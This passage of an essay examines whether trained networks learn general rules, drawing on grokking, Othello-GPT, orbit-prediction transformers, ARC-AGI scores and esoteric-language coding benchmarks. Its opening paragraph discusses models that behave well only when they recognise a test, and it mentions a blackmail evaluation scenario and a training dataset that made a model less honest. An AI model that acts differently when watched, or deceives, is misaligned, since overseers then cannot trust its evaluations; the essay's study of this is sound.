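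To separate two rules, testers have to think of the rival and find a case where it predicts something different, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. The rule "behave well during tests" is especially hard to exclude because it fits every good test result if the model can tell tests from ordinary use. It works like grue, with the test in place of the date. OpenAI suggests that documents about good behaviour may make models better at recognising tests instead of making them better behaved. Kutasov and colleagues reduced this problem by experimenting on models whose pretraining came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They still warn that Claude Opus 4.5's 0% misbehaviour score on these tests does not guarantee that it is safe in all situations.

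Reading the training data is not a reliable way to predict how a model will behave after training. Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers examples from 64 datasets and asked them to predict a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time and a leading language model 86%, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues also mention a dataset for teaching business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing the model.

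Measurements on other models can help. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject and measured how often they gave it on others. If p is the rate on the training subject and q the rate on another subject, they found that approximately

Φ⁻¹(q) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. For example, if α is −0.5 and β is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time will give unsafe advice about home repairs 50% of the time. If the first rate falls to 50%, the second falls to 31%.

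Changing the length of training or the learning rate reduced the spread of the bad behaviour to other subjects mostly because the models learned it less well. Adjusting only the last three layers let the models learn the unsafe medical advice with less effect on other subjects. This is direct evidence that whether a model learns a narrow or a broad rule depends partly on which parameters the training can change.

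When Mukherjee and colleagues used four of the models to predict the fifth, the line typically explained about two-thirds of the variation in unsafe advice on other subjects. The predictions were better for some models than for others. When the models were trained on unsafe sports advice and tested on medical questions, β was between 0.39 and 0.66 for four of them but only 0.16 for the other.

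## What inspection of trained networks shows

Researchers can examine the numbers inside a trained network, as well as test its answers, to try to work out what it computes. If they find the rule that generated the data, they have a reason to expect correct answers on untested cases. But they may instead find several smaller rules that together match the data, in which case they should expect errors where those rules stop applying.

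### What would count as understanding

Freeborn proposes a deliberately undemanding definition of understanding that could apply to a person, an animal or a machine. A system understands some property of a target, such as a planet's position, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- it contains a model that is adequate for predicting the property;
- the model tracks the property without memorising it;
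- stable "bridge principles" connect parts of the model to parts of the target;
- the system itself can derive the property from the model.

For a network that plays a board game, the bridge principles include the convention that a certain symbol stands for a certain square. The last condition excludes information that only an outside investigator could extract. A memorised table gets longer with every example, while a rule stays the same length and gives the same answer when irrelevant details change.

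In one of Freeborn's examples, a network with 4,481 parameters learned the shape of a doughnut from values at separate points. The surface it learned had exactly one hole, which Freeborn counts as understanding that property. But any close enough fit to a doughnut has one hole, so in this case Freeborn's definition of understanding requires little more than accuracy.

Other definitions of understanding require more. A causal definition requires a system to predict the effects of interventions, as on Pearl's middle rung. Freeborn regards this as a richer kind of understanding and leaves it for later work. Others require grounding, meaning that a system's symbols must be connected to the things they stand for, not only to other symbols. In John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment (1980), a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rule book, and Searle concluded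 that this person understands none of it. Freeborn allows engineers' conventions to supply the connection, but a defender of grounding could object that the understanding then belongs to the engineers. Inspecting a network can show whether fitting has produced a general rule, which many critics of curve-fitting deny is possible, but it won't settle which definition is best.

### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

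Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 110 + 5 gives 2, because 115 is two more than a full turn. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. As with the 19-row table, the examples alone didn't determine the answer for any withheld pair.

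The network soon got every training pair right by memorising them, but did badly on the withheld pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the withheld pairs rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022, calling it "grokking".

From the network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it adds a and b:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and the network represents this angle by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.
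2. It combines the two angles using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The network needs several values of k because a single value doesn't separate the right answer well from the wrong ones. For 110 + 5 with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 10 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. If all five values count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 10 scores only about 1.4. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

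There is strong evidence that the network works this way. A formula with only these five cosine terms accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on the withheld pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

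Nanda and colleagues also followed the five frequencies through training and found that the general method had developed gradually, well before the test score jumped. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers had been interfering with it as noise. The score jumped when weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed them. Without some such penalty, the network didn't grok. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes this as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. The penalty favours the circuit that gets the same result with smaller parameters, and a memorising circuit needs larger parameters with every additional example. This fits the finding in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) that grokking is slower and more difficult when the network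 is trained on a smaller share of the pairs, especially for formulas more complicated than addition.

Gauss started with the form of Kepler's ellipse when he fitted the orbit of Ceres, but nobody had given this network any trigonometry. Training produced a general rule by adjusting the network's parameters to reduce its error on examples. The rule is still narrow. The withheld pairs were a random sample, so the network generalised within the training distribution, and it has no symbol for 113 and can't add modulo 114. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that some networks solve the same problem with a different algorithm, which they called "pizza" to distinguish it from this "clock", and that one network can contain several algorithms at once.

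### A board the network never saw

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so which moves are legal depends on the position. Freeborn describes how Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves alone, without giving it the rules or an image of the board. The network predicted legal moves very accurately, even when the researchers left large parts of the tree of possible games out of its training data.

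Li and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict Othello moves kept track of the board. They used probes, which are small separate models trained to read some quantity from a network's internal numbers. Their best probes were wrong about only 2% of squares, while the same kind of probe failed on an untrained network. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore changed the internal numbers so that the probe's output matched a different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. This worked even for positions that can't occur in a real game. Neel Nanda later found that a much simpler probe was enough if it classified pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

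In 2024 other researchers analysed the computations in an Othello network and concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent model of the game. One heuristic might be to flip a particular disc when a certain move occurs and a certain neighbouring square is full. The two findings are compatible, because a network could represent the whole board and still update it with hundreds of local rules. Its representation of the board would then be reliable only in positions that those rules cover.

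Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested Othello networks with an "inductive bias probe", which examines how a network generalises when it learns something new, not the numbers inside it. They assigned each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises according to board positions should give the same label to two move lists that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to lists that lead to different boards.

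On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. It was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. This makes sense because its training rewarded only predicting legal moves.

However, an untrained transformer did as well as the pretrained one on the probe's first measure (0.71) and better on the second (0.84). But when Vafa and colleagues trained both networks to identify which colour had more discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Learning to predict moves had evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the probe's scores didn't show.

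### Planets without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler did, could also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The network was given a sequence of positions and predicted the next ones. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems that were not in its training data.

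In Newton's mechanics, a planet's motion follows from its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. For their probe, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict simple functions of this state and compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model given the true state. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

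They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces, its predictions for our solar system were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned the network on about 9,000 systems and then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, including sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) and cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The same search on an oracle's predictions found Newton's law in all five samples.

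Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. The formulas probably differ because the network's predictions follow no short law and the search fitted noise. The five samples were drawn at random from one test set, so we should not expect the network to treat them differently. The second formula above is also almost constant, because no planet's mass exceeded a thousandth of the Sun's. This is still a clear failure, since the oracle's predictions did follow a law.

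In a small additional test, the researchers gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and the force at 10 of 450 times, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. These models had certainly read about Newton's law, so they probably had trouble recognising that it applied.

### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

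Two research groups published follow-ups in February 2026. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and estimated the forces with a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's estimates correlated with the true forces at 0.91. After full fine-tuning, the network's own estimates correlated at only 0.05. A linear probe on the raw positions reached 0.45, so most of the first probe's success depended on what the network had computed.

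Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's representations of speed and distance but left its representation of mass intact. They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system, but less clearly to the test that produced the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say they sampled stars of many masses for that one.

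Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, probe correlations were at most about 0.2 for networks that predicted the explosion badly. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because the network learned something new during fine-tuning.

The linear probe didn't recover Newton's law exactly either. Its estimates were off by about 25% on average, and the formula that fitted them was 1/r² plus a leftover term, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². Vafa and colleagues had already argued against relying on such probes, because many quantities may be readable from a network that makes no use of them. The objection is serious if understanding has to be usable for new questions. The network failed when it had to answer a new question itself, and by Freeborn's fourth condition, information that only an outside probe can extract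 doesn't count. The probe result shows that training on positions produced much of what is needed to calculate forces, but not that the network could use it.

### Kepler's rule or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to choices that Vafa and colleagues made when they designed the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each by a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had learned the order of the intervals only roughly. In its representation, a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which a network can't calculate accurately from such a poor representation of position.

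Liu and colleagues then trained their own transformers on simpler orbits. They supplied positions as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. What the networks learned depended on how many earlier positions they received as input.

| Earlier positions visible | Variation in the force that a linear probe explains | Variation in the ellipse's dimensions that a linear probe explains |
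|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, a network can work out the ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. With only two, it is easier to use Newton's method. If the positions are Δt apart, then

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt²,

so the network needs the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

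The two networks contain different rules, and both rules are correct for these orbits. The network with the ellipse made more accurate predictions, because errors in single positions affected it less. A network can therefore contain a correct rule for its data and still fail a test for Newton's law. Liu and colleagues expect the force rule to work better in radically new situations, but they didn't test this. Their expectation is plausible, since an ellipse is no help when three bodies of similar mass attract one another. The central body had the same mass in all their orbits, so the network never had to learn how force depends on that mass. The researchers themselves limited the network to two positions, because they knew that Newton's equations need no more.

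Freeborn reports a similar contrast using some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. A network trained to predict the planet's position in the sky directly from the date produced a reasonable curve but no orbit. When Freeborn built Kepler's ellipse into the system so that it had to learn only the ellipse's dimensions, the system learned an eccentricity of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days, close to the modern values of 0.093 and 687 days.

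### Tracing unfamiliar inputs inside a network

All these studies looked for a rule that the researchers already knew. *At the Edge of Understanding* instead looks for signs that a network has reached the limits of what it can handle. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite another network's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For the small model trained on correctly spelled children's stories, the collection had 4,096 features for describing 512 internal numbers.

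When the researchers put a typo in every word of a story, the number of active features rose by nearly 30%. They interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar text. But the autoencoder had also been trained only on clean stories, so the increase may partly reflect how poorly the autoencoder handles typos.

They found a similar increase in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model Meta released in 2024. When only 5% of the words had typos, its score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its written reasoning usually suggested it had detected the typos. The training data for these models must have contained plenty of typos, so inputs don't have to be entirely new to cause errors.

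The method is useful even if the extra features aren't really concepts. Counting them before the model begins to answer gives an early warning that an input is unusual. The researchers also combined the count with the autoencoder's reconstruction error into a score for choosing further training examples. Training the small model on high-scoring examples reduced its loss by over 3% more than training it on the lowest-scoring ones. But the method doesn't reveal what rule the network is following, or whether that rule will fail on a particular unusual input.

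### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems often have understanding in the undemanding sense, but it is usually fragmented. They tend to track real patterns without deriving them from deeper principles, and they represent these patterns in variables that people find unnatural, as Othello-GPT did with "mine" and "theirs". Their knowledge is also poorly unified, so evidence for one part of it gives little support to the rest. For example, the addition network's correct answer to 3 + 4 became a reason to trust it on 50 + 60 only after it grokked, because the same method then produced both answers.

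Freeborn gives two main reasons to expect networks to learn a patchwork of fragments. Large networks can fit almost anything, including random labels, so patchwork solutions are always available. Training also rewards only low error on the examples, and a patchwork is often the easiest way to achieve it. Freeborn cites a study by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than memorised sums or a general algorithm.

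This is a reasonable summary of the evidence so far, but the word "usually" has little support. Freeborn's four examples are all successes to some degree, so the claim that fragmentation is typical depends on other people's studies. Those studies cover a few networks and tasks, which weren't chosen to be representative. Researchers tend to study tasks with a known rule, because otherwise they wouldn't know what to look for.

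A failure to find a rule is also weaker evidence than a success. The simple probe of Othello-GPT worked only after Nanda changed the variables, and the orbit network showed much less evidence of a rule after fine-tuning than before. By contrast, the addition network is a clear counterexample to the claim that fitting parameters to data can never produce a general rule. But we can't infer from it how often training produces general rules in a large language model, because most of such a model's many abilities have no known rule to compare against.

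## How current models do on unfamiliar tasks

Developers keep most of their training text secret, so anyone testing one of the strongest language models on something new has to invent a task or find one that very few people have written about.

Scores on published test questions are unreliable because of contamination, the presence of test answers, or close copies of them, in the training data. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, cite a 2024 check in which Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new arithmetic problems in the style of a popular set. The accuracy of some models was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Gupta and colleagues found that reordering the answers in the multiple-choice test MMLU could lower accuracy by up to 13%. Reordering wouldn't affect the accuracy of a model that relied only on knowledge of the subject.

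### Chollet's database and his puzzles

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet describes a trained model as a static database. Once training has fixed its parameters, the model can only retrieve a stored item or something in between two stored items. On this account, a language model has collected millions of small text-processing programs, and a prompt is used to look one up. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers, because the familiar trick question compares one kilo of each. Chollet says developers later patched such failures one at a time, so a right answer to a well-known trick question is weak evidence of what a model can do.

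The account makes the testable prediction that a model will fail on any problem with no direct equivalent in its training data, however simple. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and unlike anything a model has stored. In each puzzle, a solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

In an invented puzzle of the same style, the first input grid contains a blue square of four cells and a blue bar of two, and the square turns red in the output. The second contains a blue bar of five cells and a blue L of three, and the bar turns red. The solver then gets a grid with blue shapes of two, four and six cells. Most people would recolour only the six-cell shape, on the rule "the biggest shape turns red". But the rule "shapes with more than three cells turn red" also fits both examples, and under it the four-cell shape would turn red too. So the puzzle tests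 whether a solver's inductive bias resembles a person's, as well as whether it can find a rule.

For several years the results supported Chollet. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the winner of a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through possible programs. By early 2024 the best score was only about 34%, although developers had made language models more than 10,000 times larger. GPT-4o, used directly, scored 5%.

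In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7% on the ARC-AGI tests within a computing budget of $10,000. It scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. At launch, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models stayed below 10%, while at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts (ARC Prize, 2025). That year's contest winner reached 24% at a cost of about 20 cents a puzzle (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). A year later the winning score was 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize with programs that run offline (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

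### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to discover both by acting. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The score depends on how many actions a model takes compared with the number people needed, not just on how many games it wins.

The first results on ARC-AGI-3 were very poor. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 7.8%, although it had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

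OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of this failure to the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of moves and short notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

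Chollet accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer, but unfair to use a harness built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both setups.

| Model | Date of result | Standard setup | Developer's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | not listed |
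| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not listed |

The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, and the one that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

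### Search, practice or general ability

Three things could have raised these scores: more searching at the time of the test, more training on similar puzzles, and better general ability.

Program search alone has produced a modest result on unfamiliar puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs that reproduce each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Its programmers supplied its "core knowledge" of shapes and patterns.

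Models do better on ARC puzzles when they are trained on such puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half only on ARC puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not their final answers. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test puzzles, so only the combinations are new. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026.

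These systems took somewhat different sets of puzzles, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but neither search nor puzzle practice alone has come close to 90%. The best-documented high scorer combines these methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, started from an openly available language model and had several copies write programs for each puzzle and test them on the examples. Another stage then revised the answers. This reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. For the games, each agent tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and kept files of which ones it had confirmed or ruled out. Frieder credits many small choices in design and training rather than any single component.

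Practice almost certainly helped the commercial models too. o3 had trained on the public ARC puzzles. In its analysis of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) credits much of that year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its answer to one puzzle. It also found signs that developers had trained on ARC data, since models used the right colour for each number in the puzzles without being told which colours the numbers stood for. Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents developers from training on those exact puzzles, but they can still generate a million similar ones.

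Most of the details in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* suggest that the model has general ability, or at least that it didn't rely on brute search. With OpenAI's settings, it scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", and more effort added at most about three points. It also took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, while a program that tried moves at random until something worked would need far more. These figures don't rule out the possibility that OpenAI had trained the model on many games of this type.

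The result is hard to reconcile with Chollet's description of a static database. His textbook says that deep learning models cannot, on their own, write brand-new programs for new situations. In the maze game, with access to a code sandbox, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to find routes, others to handle combat and the patrols, and one more to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs arguably recombine familiar programming ideas, as do most programs that people write.

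The description of a network as a fitted curve is still partly right. The parameters of Frieder's agents stayed fixed while they learned a game, and everything they learned was in the text they wrote and reread. But a fixed function that keeps receiving its own earlier output can carry out procedures it couldn't complete in a single step. So even if a network is a fitted curve, a system built around it isn't necessarily limited to looking things up. Chollet himself said in September that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and moved his forecast for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

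Marcus, whose experiment with even numbers came up earlier, is more reserved. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the model a genuine advance and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of the games, but says nobody knows how robust this ability is. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

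### Programs in languages almost nobody uses

In a benchmark published in March 2026 and since revised, Sharma and Chopra test models on novel tasks by having them write programs in five "esoteric" languages, which people invented as jokes or challenges. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python and 11 under Shakespeare, one of the five, whose programs read like plays. Developers have no commercial reason to train models on these languages. Each language can express any algorithm that Python can, so the same 80 problems can be solved in all of them.

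Brainfuck, for instance, has eight commands and a row of memory cells. It has no command for adding two numbers. The program `[->+<]` adds them by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the current cell and adding 1 to the next, until the current cell reaches 0. If the cells hold 2 and 3, they end up holding 0 and 5.

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. No model solved more than 11.2% of them in the esoteric languages, even with the documentation supplied, and every problem solved was from the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. An earlier version of the *EsoLang-Bench* abstract concludes that such examples mainly activate what a model learned in training, rather than teaching it something new.

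Three months later, the same group published a test of coding agents, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra). They gave models a workspace where they could edit files and run code, and dropped Unlambda, one of the five languages. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, one of the models in the original experiment, now solved 99.7% of the problems on average.

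| Language | Projects on GitHub | GPT-5.4, best result from prompting | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code, and corrected the Python until the output worked. A human programmer would probably do the same, and turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a large part of what people mean by adapting, even if it could be seen as avoiding the unfamiliar language. Tools alone weren't enough, since Kimi K2.5 solved only 11.3% in the same workspace.

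The original gap also reflected both the rarity of these languages and their difficulty. Their inventors made them hard on purpose, and few people could write a correct Whitespace program, which consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, without running it. Sharma and Chopra attribute the different kinds of failure mainly to how rare each language is. Their numbers fit this poorly, because Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 but was harder for every model that solved anything in either.

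### The Novelty Horizon

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* makes the much stronger claim that language models cannot generate valid scientific data beyond their training distribution. It places a task beyond the horizon if the task lies outside the convex hull of the training data, requires causal reasoning that the learned correlations don't contain, or depends on information from after the training cutoff.

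The evidence comes from one short-circuit experiment, in which diodes limit the voltage. A language model wrote a script to generate measurements, first from basic facts about the circuit and then from the full experimental procedure. The paper compares both sets with real measurements. The generated voltages and currents obeyed Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, while the real ones deviated by about 6 × 10⁻³ ohms. With the full procedure, the model's data also stayed below 0.3 volts, the wrong range for this circuit, and had far too many extreme values.

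These errors are real and are a warning against replacing measurements with invented data, but they don't support a general limit. The main comparison used a single model, which the abstract doesn't name. A deviation of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ is the size of a computer's rounding error, so the script evidently calculated one quantity from the others without adding independent measurement noise. A student's first simulation might well do the same, and a few more lines of code would add the noise. The wrong voltage range is a more serious mistake, but one wrong simulation doesn't prove that no model could write a correct one.

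The definition also doesn't support the conclusion. Models routinely handle cases outside the convex hull, so lying outside it can't explain a failure. The paper doesn't calculate a hull, but places the ordinary form of Ohm's law inside because it is common in textbooks and the diode circuit outside because few texts discuss it, which is a judgement about familiarity. The circuit is also supposed to meet all three conditions, so the experiment couldn't show which of them mattered. On the third condition, OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This shows a model coping with something later than its training text, though it isn't scientific data.

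### How long the limits lasted

A failure on a test of this kind shows only that one model, in one setup, did not do the task. The cause may be the harness, the lack of an interpreter or too little computing, as it partly was for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4. One success on a hidden task is enough to refute the claim that models *cannot* do such tasks, although the developer may have trained the model on something similar. This is a particular worry with published tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in July 2026, for $2,986, but its designers could have studied those games beforehand.

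Several such claims were out of date within months. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 "scandalous", and by 3 September 2026 another OpenAI model had scored 99.9%. The claim about esoteric languages, made in March, was out of date by June. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need many more actions than people even after they began to win the games, but this was wrong for GPT-6 Astra.

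This record is a reason to doubt the next claim that some task is out of reach, but it overstates how fast models improve in general, because people publish benchmarks that current models fail and developers then work on those failures. Progress on tasks without a benchmark may be slower and is harder to measure. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones.

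## Models trained only on texts from before a discovery

Keeping a test secret doesn't prevent developers from training on something similar. A vintage language model can avoid this problem because it is trained only on text from before a chosen date. If it arrived at a discovery that people made after that date, it could not have read the answer, as long as its training data contained no later text.

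### The 1911 proposal and the Einstein Test

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis sees this as a test for artificial general intelligence, according to 张 (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper's account of Philip Ball's feature in *Nature*.

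In May, five researchers published a more detailed procedure, which they called the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit the system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and prepares a dataset of what people knew before it. The system gets no other outside knowledge.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without stressing facts whose importance became clear only later.
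4. The system may ask for experimental results. A team supplies them if the experiment was possible at the time. If it wasn't, the system may design another, which the team has to carry out.

The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or goes beyond it, and fails if it stops without an answer or keeps giving a wrong one. The proposal leaves open how much time and computing to allow and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce.

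If the committee chooses the breakthrough after the network is built, the developers can't design the network around it. Developers who knew that the target was general relativity could build in curved geometry, much as Xu and colleagues built the inverse-square law into their network. Letting the learner ask for experiments also matters, because the causal hierarchy theorem limits only what a learner can conclude from observations.

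Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that acceleration and gravity are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A model trained on a complete library from 1911 would have both papers. Zahavy doubts only that a language model could choose such axioms, so success by a model that had already read this one would not refute most of that argument. A 1906 cutoff would test it more directly.

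### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried an earlier cutoff. Hla trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla wanted to know whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and special and general relativity. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and included Einstein's thought experiment about an accelerating lift.

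The model failed in most cases but occasionally produced a fragment that sounded right. It once explained the photoelectric effect by proposing that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 suggestion that light carries its energy in separate packets. The model did not develop the idea further. More often, 张 reports, it imitated the phrasing of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

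The fragment about pulses may not be new either. In the 1890s the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays consist of a large number of independent pulses, so the model could have taken the phrase from its training text and applied it to ordinary light. Applying an old idea to a different phenomenon can advance physics, but one sentence isn't enough to tell whether reasoning led the model to do this.

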